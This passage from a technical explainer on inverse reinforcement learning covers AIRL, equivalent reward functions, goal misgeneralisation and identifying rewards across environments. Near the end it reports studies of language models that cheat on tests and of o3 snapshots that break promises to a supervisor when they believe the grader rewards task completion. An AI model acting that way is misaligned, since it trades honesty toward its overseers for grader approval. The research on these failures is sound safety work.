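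The advantage is a particularly bad choice of reward if the dynamics change. Every action that was optimal has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. An agent that keeps taking the old optimal actions earns 0 at every step, and no policy can earn more, whatever the actions now do. The advantage thus rewards imitating the old policy under all dynamics. In the example with X and Y, "right" has an advantage of 0 and "left" has an advantage of −0.9, before and after the swap. The delivery robot from the first section would have the same problem. Driving has an advantage of 0 in both states, and waiting has an advantage of −5 at the depot and −4 at the shop. If a wiring fault swapped the two commands, a robot maximising these advantages would keep giving the command "drive" and never leave the depot.

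The version that depends on the next state, R(s, a, s') + γV⋆(s') − V⋆(s), is ordinary potential shaping, so it still has the same optimal policies as R after the fault. On a floor where every action has only one outcome, the two versions give the same reward on every transition that occurs, so we can't distinguish them using data from that floor.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues wanted to learn reward functions that keep working when the dynamics change. They call a reward function disentangled, for a given set of dynamics, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward function under all of them. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two components against each other. A policy tries to behave like the expert, and a classifier called the discriminator tries to tell the expert's transitions from the policy's. The discriminator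 estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where f is a learned function and π is the current policy. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s).

When the policy is indistinguishable from the expert, the discriminator's best output is D = 1/2, so exp(f) must equal π(a | s). The paper assumes that the expert acts somewhat randomly, with better actions exponentially more likely, which makes log π(a | s) the advantage. An unrestricted f therefore becomes the advantage function, which is the wrong function to transfer to a new environment.

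The remedy is to give the shaping a place of its own. AIRL splits f into two learned functions,

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

and keeps only g as the reward function. The example with X and Y shows how this works. The advantage of "right" exceeds that of "left" by 0.9, and g is the same for both buttons because it sees only the state. The difference must come from 0.9h(X) − 0.9h(Y), so h(X) is 1 higher than h(Y). Leaving is the only option at X and at Y, so f must be 0 there, and it follows that g(X) is also 1 higher than g(Y). AIRL has recovered the fact that X gives 1 more than Y, which remains true when the controls change.

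Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h equals the value function up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, every action has a single outcome, and all the states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The paper also claims a converse, that a reward function disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone. This is too strong as stated, because a shaping term that depends on the next state preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics. The proof considers only rewards on states and actions, where the shaping term is averaged over next states and fails when the dynamics change.

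The first experiment used small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where taking any action in one state gave a reward of 1. AIRL with a state-only g recovered the true reward function up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage. Under new random dynamics, the state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the shaped advantage led to policies only marginally better than random ones.

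In the second experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. The way round a wall was on the left during learning and on the right during testing. In the third, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs for the test. For each learned reward function, they trained a new policy in the changed environment. The table gives mean scores over five runs, where higher is better. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories, and GAIL copies the expert's policy without recovering a reward function.

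| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, reward on states | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy transferred directly | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward from AIRL did nearly as well as the true reward. With the state-action rewards, the point followed its old path, which the wall now blocked. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl with its two hind legs, and no other method that learned from demonstrations got it to move forward. Even so, it scored only about 41% as high as an ant trained on the true reward. GAN-GCL did badly with either form of reward, so restricting the reward to states isn't enough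 if the method struggles to learn the original task.

Restricting the reward function to states gives it a better chance of working in a new environment, but can lower performance in the original one. On a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions, slightly above the expert's 1,811.2, but only 891.9 with a reward on states alone.

### What later work found

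AIRL became a standard baseline, and other researchers often reported that its rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to the algorithm that trains the policy. Several groups had replaced the original algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from less data and adds a bonus for random behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that SAC improves imitation of the expert but distorts the learned reward. When the expert maximises return alone and the learner also receives the bonus, the learned reward contains an extra term that depends on the imitated policy, and through it on the old dynamics. They therefore learn the reward with PPO, an algorithm that maximises return without the bonus, and use SAC only to train a policy in the new environment. They report that this combination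 improves transfer on several mazes and the ant.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that earlier research overlooked the choice of algorithm, which affects how stably AIRL recovers a reward. More recent results for AIRL are not encouraging. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists normalised transfer scores from May 2026 of 6 for AIRL and 96 for TRIRL, a newer method.

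The theory also needed correcting. Fu and colleagues state one of their theorems for dynamics with chance outcomes, provided that all states are linked. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which this isn't enough. From the middle state, the agent stays or moves to either of the other two, each with probability 1/3, and it can never leave those two. The middle state links all three, but according to Zhang and colleagues AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward there. They propose instead that the rank of P − I, which is its number of linearly independent rows, must be one less than the number of states. Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, and I is the identity matrix.

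Neither condition is sufficient in general. Suppose there are two states, and every action leads to either of them with probability 1/2. The states are linked, and P − I has rank 1, as the new condition requires. But all actions have the same effect, so an agent that receives a reward of 1 in the first state behaves the same as one that receives no reward anywhere. The first state's reward therefore cannot be inferred from behaviour in this environment, although it would matter a great deal under new dynamics that let the agent choose where to stay. The error in the original proof is the step from equal average potentials to equal potentials. If two actions lead to the same average potential, the states they lead to need not have the same potential, unless each action has a single outcome.

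Exact transfer is unrealistic with limited data, so *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, behaviour optimal for the learned reward is within ε of optimal for the true reward. The paper learns from experts who share one reward but act under different dynamics. Such demonstrations are hard to collect, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which dynamics to observe experts under.

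### Agreement under every transition function

Positive scaling and potential shaping (on next states) leave a reward function's ranking of policies unchanged under any transition dynamics, even when the next state depends on the whole history. Skalse proves that these are the only changes that preserve preferences over all lotteries of trajectories from a given starting state, including trajectories that are impossible under the current dynamics.

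Two reward functions may have the same optimal policies under every transition function even if they do not differ by potential shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping is the only addition to a reward function that is always safe. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, explains that "always" means the addition F must preserve the optimal policy for all transition functions and for all original reward functions. An F that is not potential shaping fails this requirement, but it may still be harmless under all dynamics for one particular reward function.

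Skalse's pair from the previous section is an example. In the first version, an action in the first state earns a reward of 1 if the agent stays there and 0.5 if it moves. The second version swaps these rewards. It acts like a scaled copy of the first, but the scaling factor depends on the dynamics and is 0.5 if the agent always stays and 2 if it always moves. The example also works with any positive number ε in place of the 0.5 reward.

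The difference between the two versions is F = −0.5 for staying and +0.5 for moving, which no potential produces. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, but adding F makes staying worse than doing something else. The best action can also differ between the original pair. Suppose another action in the first state gives 0.75 and has the same effect on where the agent goes. If the agent always stays, the original action is better under the first version (1 against 0.75), and the new one is better under the second (0.75 against 0.5).

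Two reward functions also have the same optimal policies under all dynamics if they are never positive, they are zero on exactly the same transitions, and every state has an action that gives zero whatever happens next. The best possible return is then 0, so the optimal policies are those that never risk a penalty, regardless of the penalties' sizes. The argument fails if some state has no action that guarantees zero. For example, suppose an agent has only two actions, with rewards of −1 and −2 under one reward function and −2 and −1 under the other. The condition on zeros holds because neither function is ever zero, but the optimal actions differ.

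If two reward functions have penalties that depend only on the action, and an action with no penalty is available, the same policies are optimal for both under all transition functions. The two reward functions can still rank the other policies differently. One might conjecture that this is the only kind of exception, and that any other two reward functions with the same optimal policies under all transition functions also rank all policies the same way under all of them.

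Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies under all transition dynamics and still rank other policies differently. One example has two states, x and y, four actions and a discount factor of 0.5. Under both reward functions, actions A1 and A2 each give 10 in x and 11 in y. In both states, action B gives 0 and action C gives −1 under the first reward function, and these values are swapped under the second. An agent that always takes A1 earns at least 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20. No policy can earn more than 22, so an agent that starts with B or C earns at most 0 + 0.5 × 22 = 11. B and C are therefore never optimal, and the reward functions agree on A1 and A2, so they have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. Those policies depend on the dynamics, because the better of A1 and A2 is the one more likely to lead to y. But "always B" has a return of 0 and "always C" a return of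 −2 under the first reward function, and these returns are swapped under the second.

The conjecture still fails if we consider only policies that are optimal under some dynamics. Suppose a driver can park legally for free, or park in one of two streets where parking is forbidden but free unless a warden comes. One schedule sets the fine at 1 in the first street and 2 in the second, and another schedule reverses them. Under both schedules, parking in a street is optimal only if the warden never goes there, so the optimal policies depend on the warden's habits and are the same for both schedules. Each street is an optimal choice for some habits, so the restriction excludes neither. But if the warden always visits both, which street is worse depends on the schedule. Someone who watched perfectly rational drivers under every possible pattern of patrols still could not tell which street carried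 the higher fine.

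## When the agent meets unfamiliar states

Two reward functions that lead to the same optimal behavior during training can have different optimal actions in a state the agent never visited during training, even if the dynamics don't change.

An agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. It moves one cell left or right per step, and the episode ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. A coin always lies in cell 5. One reward function, "reach the coin", gives 1 for entering the cell with the coin, and another, "reach the end", gives 1 for entering cell 5. With γ = 0.9, the best policy under both is to keep walking right, which earns 0.9 because the reward comes on the second step.

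While the coin is in cell 5, the two reward functions give the same reward for every step the agent can take, so they rank all policies the same way. If someone puts the coin in cell 1, walking left earns 0.9 under "reach the coin" and 0 under "reach the end", while walking right earns 0 under the first and 0.9 under the second.

The controls work as before. A state consists of the agent's position and the coin's position, and no action moves the coin, so the agent can't get from a state with the coin on the right to one with the coin on the left, however erratically it behaves. Restricting rewards to functions of the state helped in some cases when the dynamics changed, but it doesn't help here because both reward functions can depend on the state alone.

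### What an optimal agent's path leaves open

The agent could also turn left at the start, but an optimal agent never does, so watching it doesn't show what it would do in cell 2. Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions fit such observations. They assume that the agent sometimes takes each optimal action, so its paths reveal every optimal action in the states it visits.

Their answer loosens the earlier condition for two reward functions R₁ and R₂ to have the same optimal policies. The optimal value function Ψ of R₂ must still satisfy E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s), but equality now holds exactly for the actions in a set O(s). This set must contain exactly the actions that are optimal under the true reward function R₁ if the agent visits s, and can be any nonempty set of actions otherwise. So for any choice of behaviour in the unvisited states, some reward function makes that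 behaviour optimal there and still explains everything the agent did.

The rewards around the unvisited states are still constrained, because a path that leads there must not become attractive. In the corridor, Ψ is 0.9 at cell 3. Suppose cell 1 held a treasure worth 100. An agent in cell 2 would take it, so Ψ would be 100 at cell 2, and a step left from cell 3 would be worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. The agent would then walk left, which contradicts the observations. The treasure is consistent with them only if the step from cell 3 to cell 2 carries a penalty greater than 89.1. With a penalty of 90, that step is worth −90 + 90 = 0, which is less than 0.9, so walking right is still best.

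A reward function with 100 in cell 1 and a penalty of 90 on the way there explains the agent's walks as well as "reach the coin" does. But if the agent starts in cell 2, its best first step is left under this reward function, whereas "reach the coin" would send it right. Skalse and colleagues say that the rewards for leaving the visited states may have to "compensate" for the value of the states beyond them.

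States with the coin in cell 1 need no such compensation, since the agent can't reach them. Watching an agent that sometimes steps left by mistake would reveal something about cell 2, but nothing about states where the coin has moved. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. Inductive bias is whatever leads an algorithm to choose one solution over another when both fit the data equally well, such as a tendency towards simple functions.

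### From observers to learners

In the corridor, an agent that receives the rewards themselves in training learns no more about the designer's reward function than it would from watching somebody else's behaviour, though rewards seem much more informative. Suppose we train one network on "reach the coin" and another on "reach the end", with the same initial weights and the same random numbers. The two networks receive the same rewards throughout training, so they end up identical. Their behaviour when someone moves the coin therefore cannot depend on which reward function the designer wrote down.

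*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines ambiguity more generally. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies in every variant of the environment that training includes, even if their rewards differ. A lemma in the paper states that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that optimises the wrong objective in new situations. The lemma doesn't establish how often this happens, which would have to be measured experimentally.

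This outcome is usually called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one the training reward was meant to encourage.

### Coins, cheese and shields

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the effect in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 such levels, the researchers tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored the coin and competently navigated to the end of the level.

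*CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a repetition of the experiment, the agent still got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This figure overstates how much the agent sought coins, since any agent that runs to the right will touch some of them in passing. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the coin less often than this calculation predicted, so the coin may have had a little influence. But *CoinRun* also gives another plausible explanation, that training had taught the agent to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

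Langosco and colleagues then varied how many training levels had randomly placed coins. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test, and higher percentages improved it further. For a perfect optimiser, any percentage above zero would break the tie. In the corridor, if the coin lay in cell 1 in 2% of episodes, always walking right would earn 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 on average, below the maximum of 0.9. It is encouraging that ordinary training also responds to such a rare difference.

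The remedy worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. An agent that always found the cheese in the upper right corner during training went there in the test too. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, probably because the corner remained a good guess. Variety in training helps to the extent that it reduces the reward for taking the shortcut, and moving the cheese by a cell or two barely reduces the reward for heading to the corner.

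Agents can also get into unfamiliar states through their own success. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent on a grid where an apple gives +1 and a collision with a monster gives −1. Picking up a shield gives no reward, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were around nearly all the time, so it made sense to collect shields. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often killed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant getting fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

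"Collect shields" and "collect apples and avoid monsters" did not fit the training rewards equally well. The agent got a positive reward for each apple it ate but never for a shield. Goal misgeneralisation can therefore occur as long as the wrong goal leads to good performance in training, even if the two goals don't have exactly the same optimal policies.

### Language models with the same training examples

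More recent experiments produce the same effect in language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, on different sets of invented documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They then gave both copies identical fine-tuning on conversations that express those preferences.

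After the fine-tuning, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the conversations had an effect, but the earlier documents determined how the model generalised from them. This fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples and uses no reward function, but the ambiguity is the same as in the corridor, because both values lead to the same answers about cheese.

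It is unclear how far this result extends. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents about a charter of intended behaviour, many of which included demonstrations of models following it. The documents improved behaviour less on clauses without demonstrations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AI, the effects of which tended to disappear after the model was also trained in reasoning. An early influence can determine how a small model generalises but still be too weak to last through the later stages of longer training.

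The context of the examples also matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding a single system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) to the fine-tuning data reduced unwanted side effects.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning. The researchers first taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to respond to multiple-choice questions labeled A or B as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the label was A and refused when it was B, and "Bob" did the opposite. At this point the model played each character about half the time.

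The researchers then rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on questions with label B fell from 0.40 to 0, though the questions differed only in their label. The model now nearly always answered as Alice. On the label A questions used in this training, a reward for answering all questions correctly is identical to a reward for answering A and refusing B. The model generalised according to the second because the researchers had built that behaviour into it beforehand. The experiment is deliberately artificial, so it proves that such failures are possible but does not estimate how common they are.

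### Why one candidate wins

When several goals perform equally well on the training data, something else must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one, or that offer more frequent rewards along the way. For example, "go right" is simpler than "go to the coin" because it doesn't require recognising a coin.

It is harder to predict which features a network will learn easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross and tested each of them in 276 mazes with unfamiliar pairs of objects.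 Here, shape tended to count for more than colour. The results differed even though both teams trained image-processing networks with the same algorithm, PPO, so a general rule such as "networks follow colour" is unsafe.

Brown and Young also found that an agent's preferences depend on its training history. Most of their agents learned to reach one object and then a different one. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that played no part in the second task. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences significantly. These effects were regular enough that a simple model of the training history could predict much of the agents' behaviour.

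A calculation by Barzdukas and colleagues shows how a small initial advantage can grow. Suppose a model mixes several fixed policies and uses policy i with probability wᵢ, which is proportional to exp(ηᵢ). Training adjusts the numbers ηᵢ in the direction that raises the average reward r̄ fastest. If policy i earns rᵢ on average, then ηᵢ changes at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Policies that earn less than the best eventually lose all their weight. If two policies both earn the highest reward r⋆, the difference η₁ − η₂ changes at the rate (w₁ − w₂)(r⋆ − r̄). If policy 1 starts with more weight, this rate is positive as long as the model still gives some weight to worse policies, so policy 1's lead grows.

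For example, suppose an agent in the corridor starts with a weight of 0.3 on "go to the end", 0.2 on "go to the coin" and 0.5 on aimless wandering, which never earns any reward. By the time the weight on wandering has fallen to 1%, "go to the end" has about 82% and "go to the coin" about 17%. Both earned the full reward throughout, and the gap between them grew only because of their different starting weights. In a real network, training also changes the policies themselves, so these numbers only illustrate a tendency.

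### A training signal or a goal?

A trained network is a large collection of numbers that turns inputs into actions. It need not contain "reach the coin", "reach the end" or any other reward function, so asking which one it follows may be a mistake. Turner (2022) raises a related objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* to the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward.

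In the algorithms Turner discusses, including PPO, the reward determines how strongly each update makes the preceding actions more or less likely. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent how it is calculated. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Training an agent with rewards doesn't by itself make it a reward optimizer.

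Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner often demonstrated that order. In the test, a new partner visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the partner, collected one penalty after another and did far worse than an agent that moves at random. Its recent reward was one of its inputs, so it had the information needed to notice the mistake.

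The objection does not undermine the evidence for goal misgeneralisation, because that evidence concerns behaviour. Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal if it accomplishes that goal well, whether or not the network represents the goal. Langosco and colleagues instead ask whether a path looks more like the pursuit of some reward or like a fixed rule for reacting to what is nearby. When they tested artificial paths through a grid, the estimated probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to where the goal used to be and 0.07 for a mostly random path.

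Behaviour in unfamiliar states can be quite systematic. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, so that a larger difference between two objects' scores meant a more reliable preference between them. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents that did badly on the true reward in new mazes did well on a proxy reward that was not used in their training.

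None of this shows that the network stores a reward function, and one of the CoinRun tests suggests that a single reward function can fail even to describe the agent. The network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated the value of each state. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, which fits a reward for going right. But its value estimates were highest just before the wall, which fits a reward for being at the wall.

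An observer also can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether the designer chose a good reward function. The reward in CoinRun was exactly right, but an observer who inferred "reach the end" from the test levels would have been right about the agent and wrong about the training reward. Equivalence between reward functions limits what training can teach an agent, however the network represents what it learns.

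Language models complicate Turner's objection because they have learned about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. In a follow-up essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner accepts that this makes reward optimisers more likely than they seemed in 2022. But Turner still argues that a model that cheats on tests is exploiting a badly specified task, which is different from seeking reward for its own sake.

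In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their work in training. A model that does what the grader rewards and a model that does what its developers want behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents. In one version, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task.

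The models were snapshots from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the end, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. This is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than cheating on tests, because the researchers changed the beliefs and measured the effect. It still doesn't meet Turner's definition, since breaking the promise also completed the task. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose.

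This kind of ambiguity is harder to remove than the one in CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few training levels was enough. The grader scores every training episode, so following the grader earns as much reward as doing what the developers want when the grader is right, and more when it makes a mistake. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that a wider range of training tasks may not be enough to remove reward-seeking.

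## Telling equivalent rewards apart by watching several environments

A new environment where two reward functions lead to different behaviour is a risk for an engineer, but it also lets an observer use the agent's behaviour as evidence about which of the two it has.

Suppose a mouse in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square y may give a smaller reward, with the mouse passing through y only when that adds no steps. Both explanations can fit every path the mouse takes in this maze, but an experimenter can move the walls to test them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example in which the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the discount factor is 0.8 and the agent walks 4 steps to y and stays there instead of walking 11 steps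 to x, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times the reward at x.

### Ambiguity that no environment can resolve

Amin and Singh call the mouse's case experimental unidentifiability, where several reward functions fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. They contrast it with representational unidentifiability, where two reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that this happens exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

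Watching optimal agents can never rule out the zero reward, so Amin and Singh only require a method to recover the reward when the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

They regard representational ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. This is right for perfect maximisers. But R1 and R3 from the three-action example also count as equivalent here, because perfect agents behave the same way under both in every environment, and their difference in scale can still affect an agent that makes mistakes. If rewards can depend on actions and their outcomes, not only on states, the ambiguity also covers the two schedules of parking fines described earlier, which rank some policies differently and so may also matter for imperfect agents.

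### Building environments to measure a reward

To work out how many environments it takes to remove the experimental part, Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can choose any dynamics. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or switch to the partner. The state where the agent settles is the better of the two. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so a knockout tournament among 1,000 states finds the best state in 10 rounds, and a second tournament finds the worst.

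For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent accepts the gamble, the experimenter raises α, and if it declines, lowers it. Each round halves the uncertainty about every state's reward at once. Seven rounds are enough for an accuracy of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which brings the total to about 27 environments. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, for d states and an accuracy of ε. The gambles play the same role as the lotteries that determine a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and like those lotteries, they do not determine the scale or the zero point.

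Real experimenters can't make a mouse jump across the maze at will, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who can only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One cell gives a reward of 10, five give 1 and the rest give 0. Their greedy method picks the maze guaranteed to exclude the largest volume of the remaining reward functions. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. The greedy method reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. With a single maze, the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings still had an error above 5, half the range of rewards.

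A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), explicitly aims to generalise to new tasks. Earlier work that used several environments mostly tried to mimic behaviour in those environments.

### What each environment leaves invisible

Two environments can be enough if the agent is entropy-regularised, meaning that it receives a bonus for randomness. Such an agent chooses better actions more often but never rules out the others, so an observer can infer how much better one action is than another, and not just which is best, as with a perfect maximiser. A constant reward would make the agent choose uniformly at random, so a zero reward no longer explains all behaviour.

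Cao and colleagues describe every reward function of the form R(s, a) that fits such an agent's policy π. Pick any number V(s) for each state. The reward function

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

then produces exactly the policy π, with V as its value function, where λ is the strength of the bonus. Write |S| and |A| for the numbers of states and actions. The reward function consists of |S||A| numbers, but the policy contains only |S|(|A| − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves |S| numbers free, one for each state.

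Two reward functions that fit the same policy differ by averaged shaping, γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). Adding two such changes or multiplying one by a constant gives another, so the changes that an observer can't detect form a subspace with |S| dimensions. A second environment has its own subspace of undetectable changes. If the agent keeps the same reward function in both environments, the observer can miss only changes that lie in both subspaces.

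The delivery robot shows how a second environment helps. For this purpose, its rewards belong to the commands "drive" and "wait", whatever the commands do. With γ = 0.5, the shaping from the earlier example changes the four rewards as follows:

| Command | Original reward | Shaped reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drive" at the depot | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| "Wait" at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Drive" at the shop | 3 | −1 | −4 |
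| "Wait" at the shop | 0 | −2 | −2 |

An observer can't see this change while the wiring is sound. If a fault swaps the commands, "drive" leaves the robot where it is and "wait" moves it. The change would then stay invisible only if it came from some potential Φ′ under the new dynamics. Since "drive" no longer moves the robot, its reward would change by 0.5Φ′(s) − Φ′(s) = −0.5Φ′(s). The changes of +2 and −4 then require Φ′ to be −4 at the depot and 8 at the shop. With these values, the reward for "wait" at the depot would have to change by 0.5 × 8 + 4 = 8, but it didn't change.

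Even a perfect maximiser now behaves differently under the two reward functions. At the shop, both commands are worth 6 under the original function, but under the shaped one "wait" is worth 6 and "drive" is worth 2.

The same calculation for an arbitrary potential shows that only constant changes to the reward are undetectable under both wirings. For each wiring, the undetectable changes form a plane in the four-dimensional space of rewards. The two planes intersect in the line of constant changes, which remain undetectable however many environments are added.

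Cao and colleagues prove the general result that two environments determine the reward function up to a constant if their invisible subspaces share only constants. The environments may differ in their dynamics or only in the discount factor. In a single environment, an observer can't separate an action's immediate reward from the value of the states it leads to, and a more patient agent gives more weight to the value of those states. If the delivery robot's wiring is sound, watching it once with γ = 0.5 and once with γ = 0.9 also leaves only a constant undetermined.

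*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that a computer can check. Each environment has a matrix with a row for every state-action pair (s, a) and a column for every state s'. Each entry is 1 if s' = s and 0 otherwise, minus γ times the probability of reaching s' from s by taking action a. The columns span the environment's invisible subspace. The subspaces of two environments share 2|S| − r dimensions, where r is the rank of their two matrices placed side by side, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when r = 2|S| − 1.

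For the robot, that means a rank of 3. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often moves did not go as intended.

### Features the agent cannot influence

Some reward changes cannot be detected by any such test. Suppose the state includes the weather, and the agent receives an extra reward whenever the sun shines. If the agent cannot affect the weather, the extra reward is the same for all policies. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such an exogenous variable, the reward cannot be identified from any number of experts, even if the weather follows different patterns in each expert's environment.

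This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't control the variable. A reward for a northerly wind, for example, would matter only if the agent could change the wind. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask only whether every reward function that fits the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour in one particular new environment. It does exactly when every change to the reward that leaves optimal behaviour the same in the old environments also does so in the new one. In a 400-state grid with changing winds, they never recovered the true reward. But the reward they inferred from four experts, each observed under a different wind distribution, led to the optimal policy under an unseen distribution, and further experts added nothing.

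Prior knowledge about the form of the reward can also help. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, productivity varies independently of the firm's decisions, and the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for 400 states. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, two experts were enough to identify the weights exactly.

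### Environments that differ too little

The rank condition either holds or fails, so it is a poor guide when data are limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) shows this with two states, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. In the first environment, every action leads to the bad state with probability 0.75. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except for one action in the bad state, for which it is 0.25 + β.

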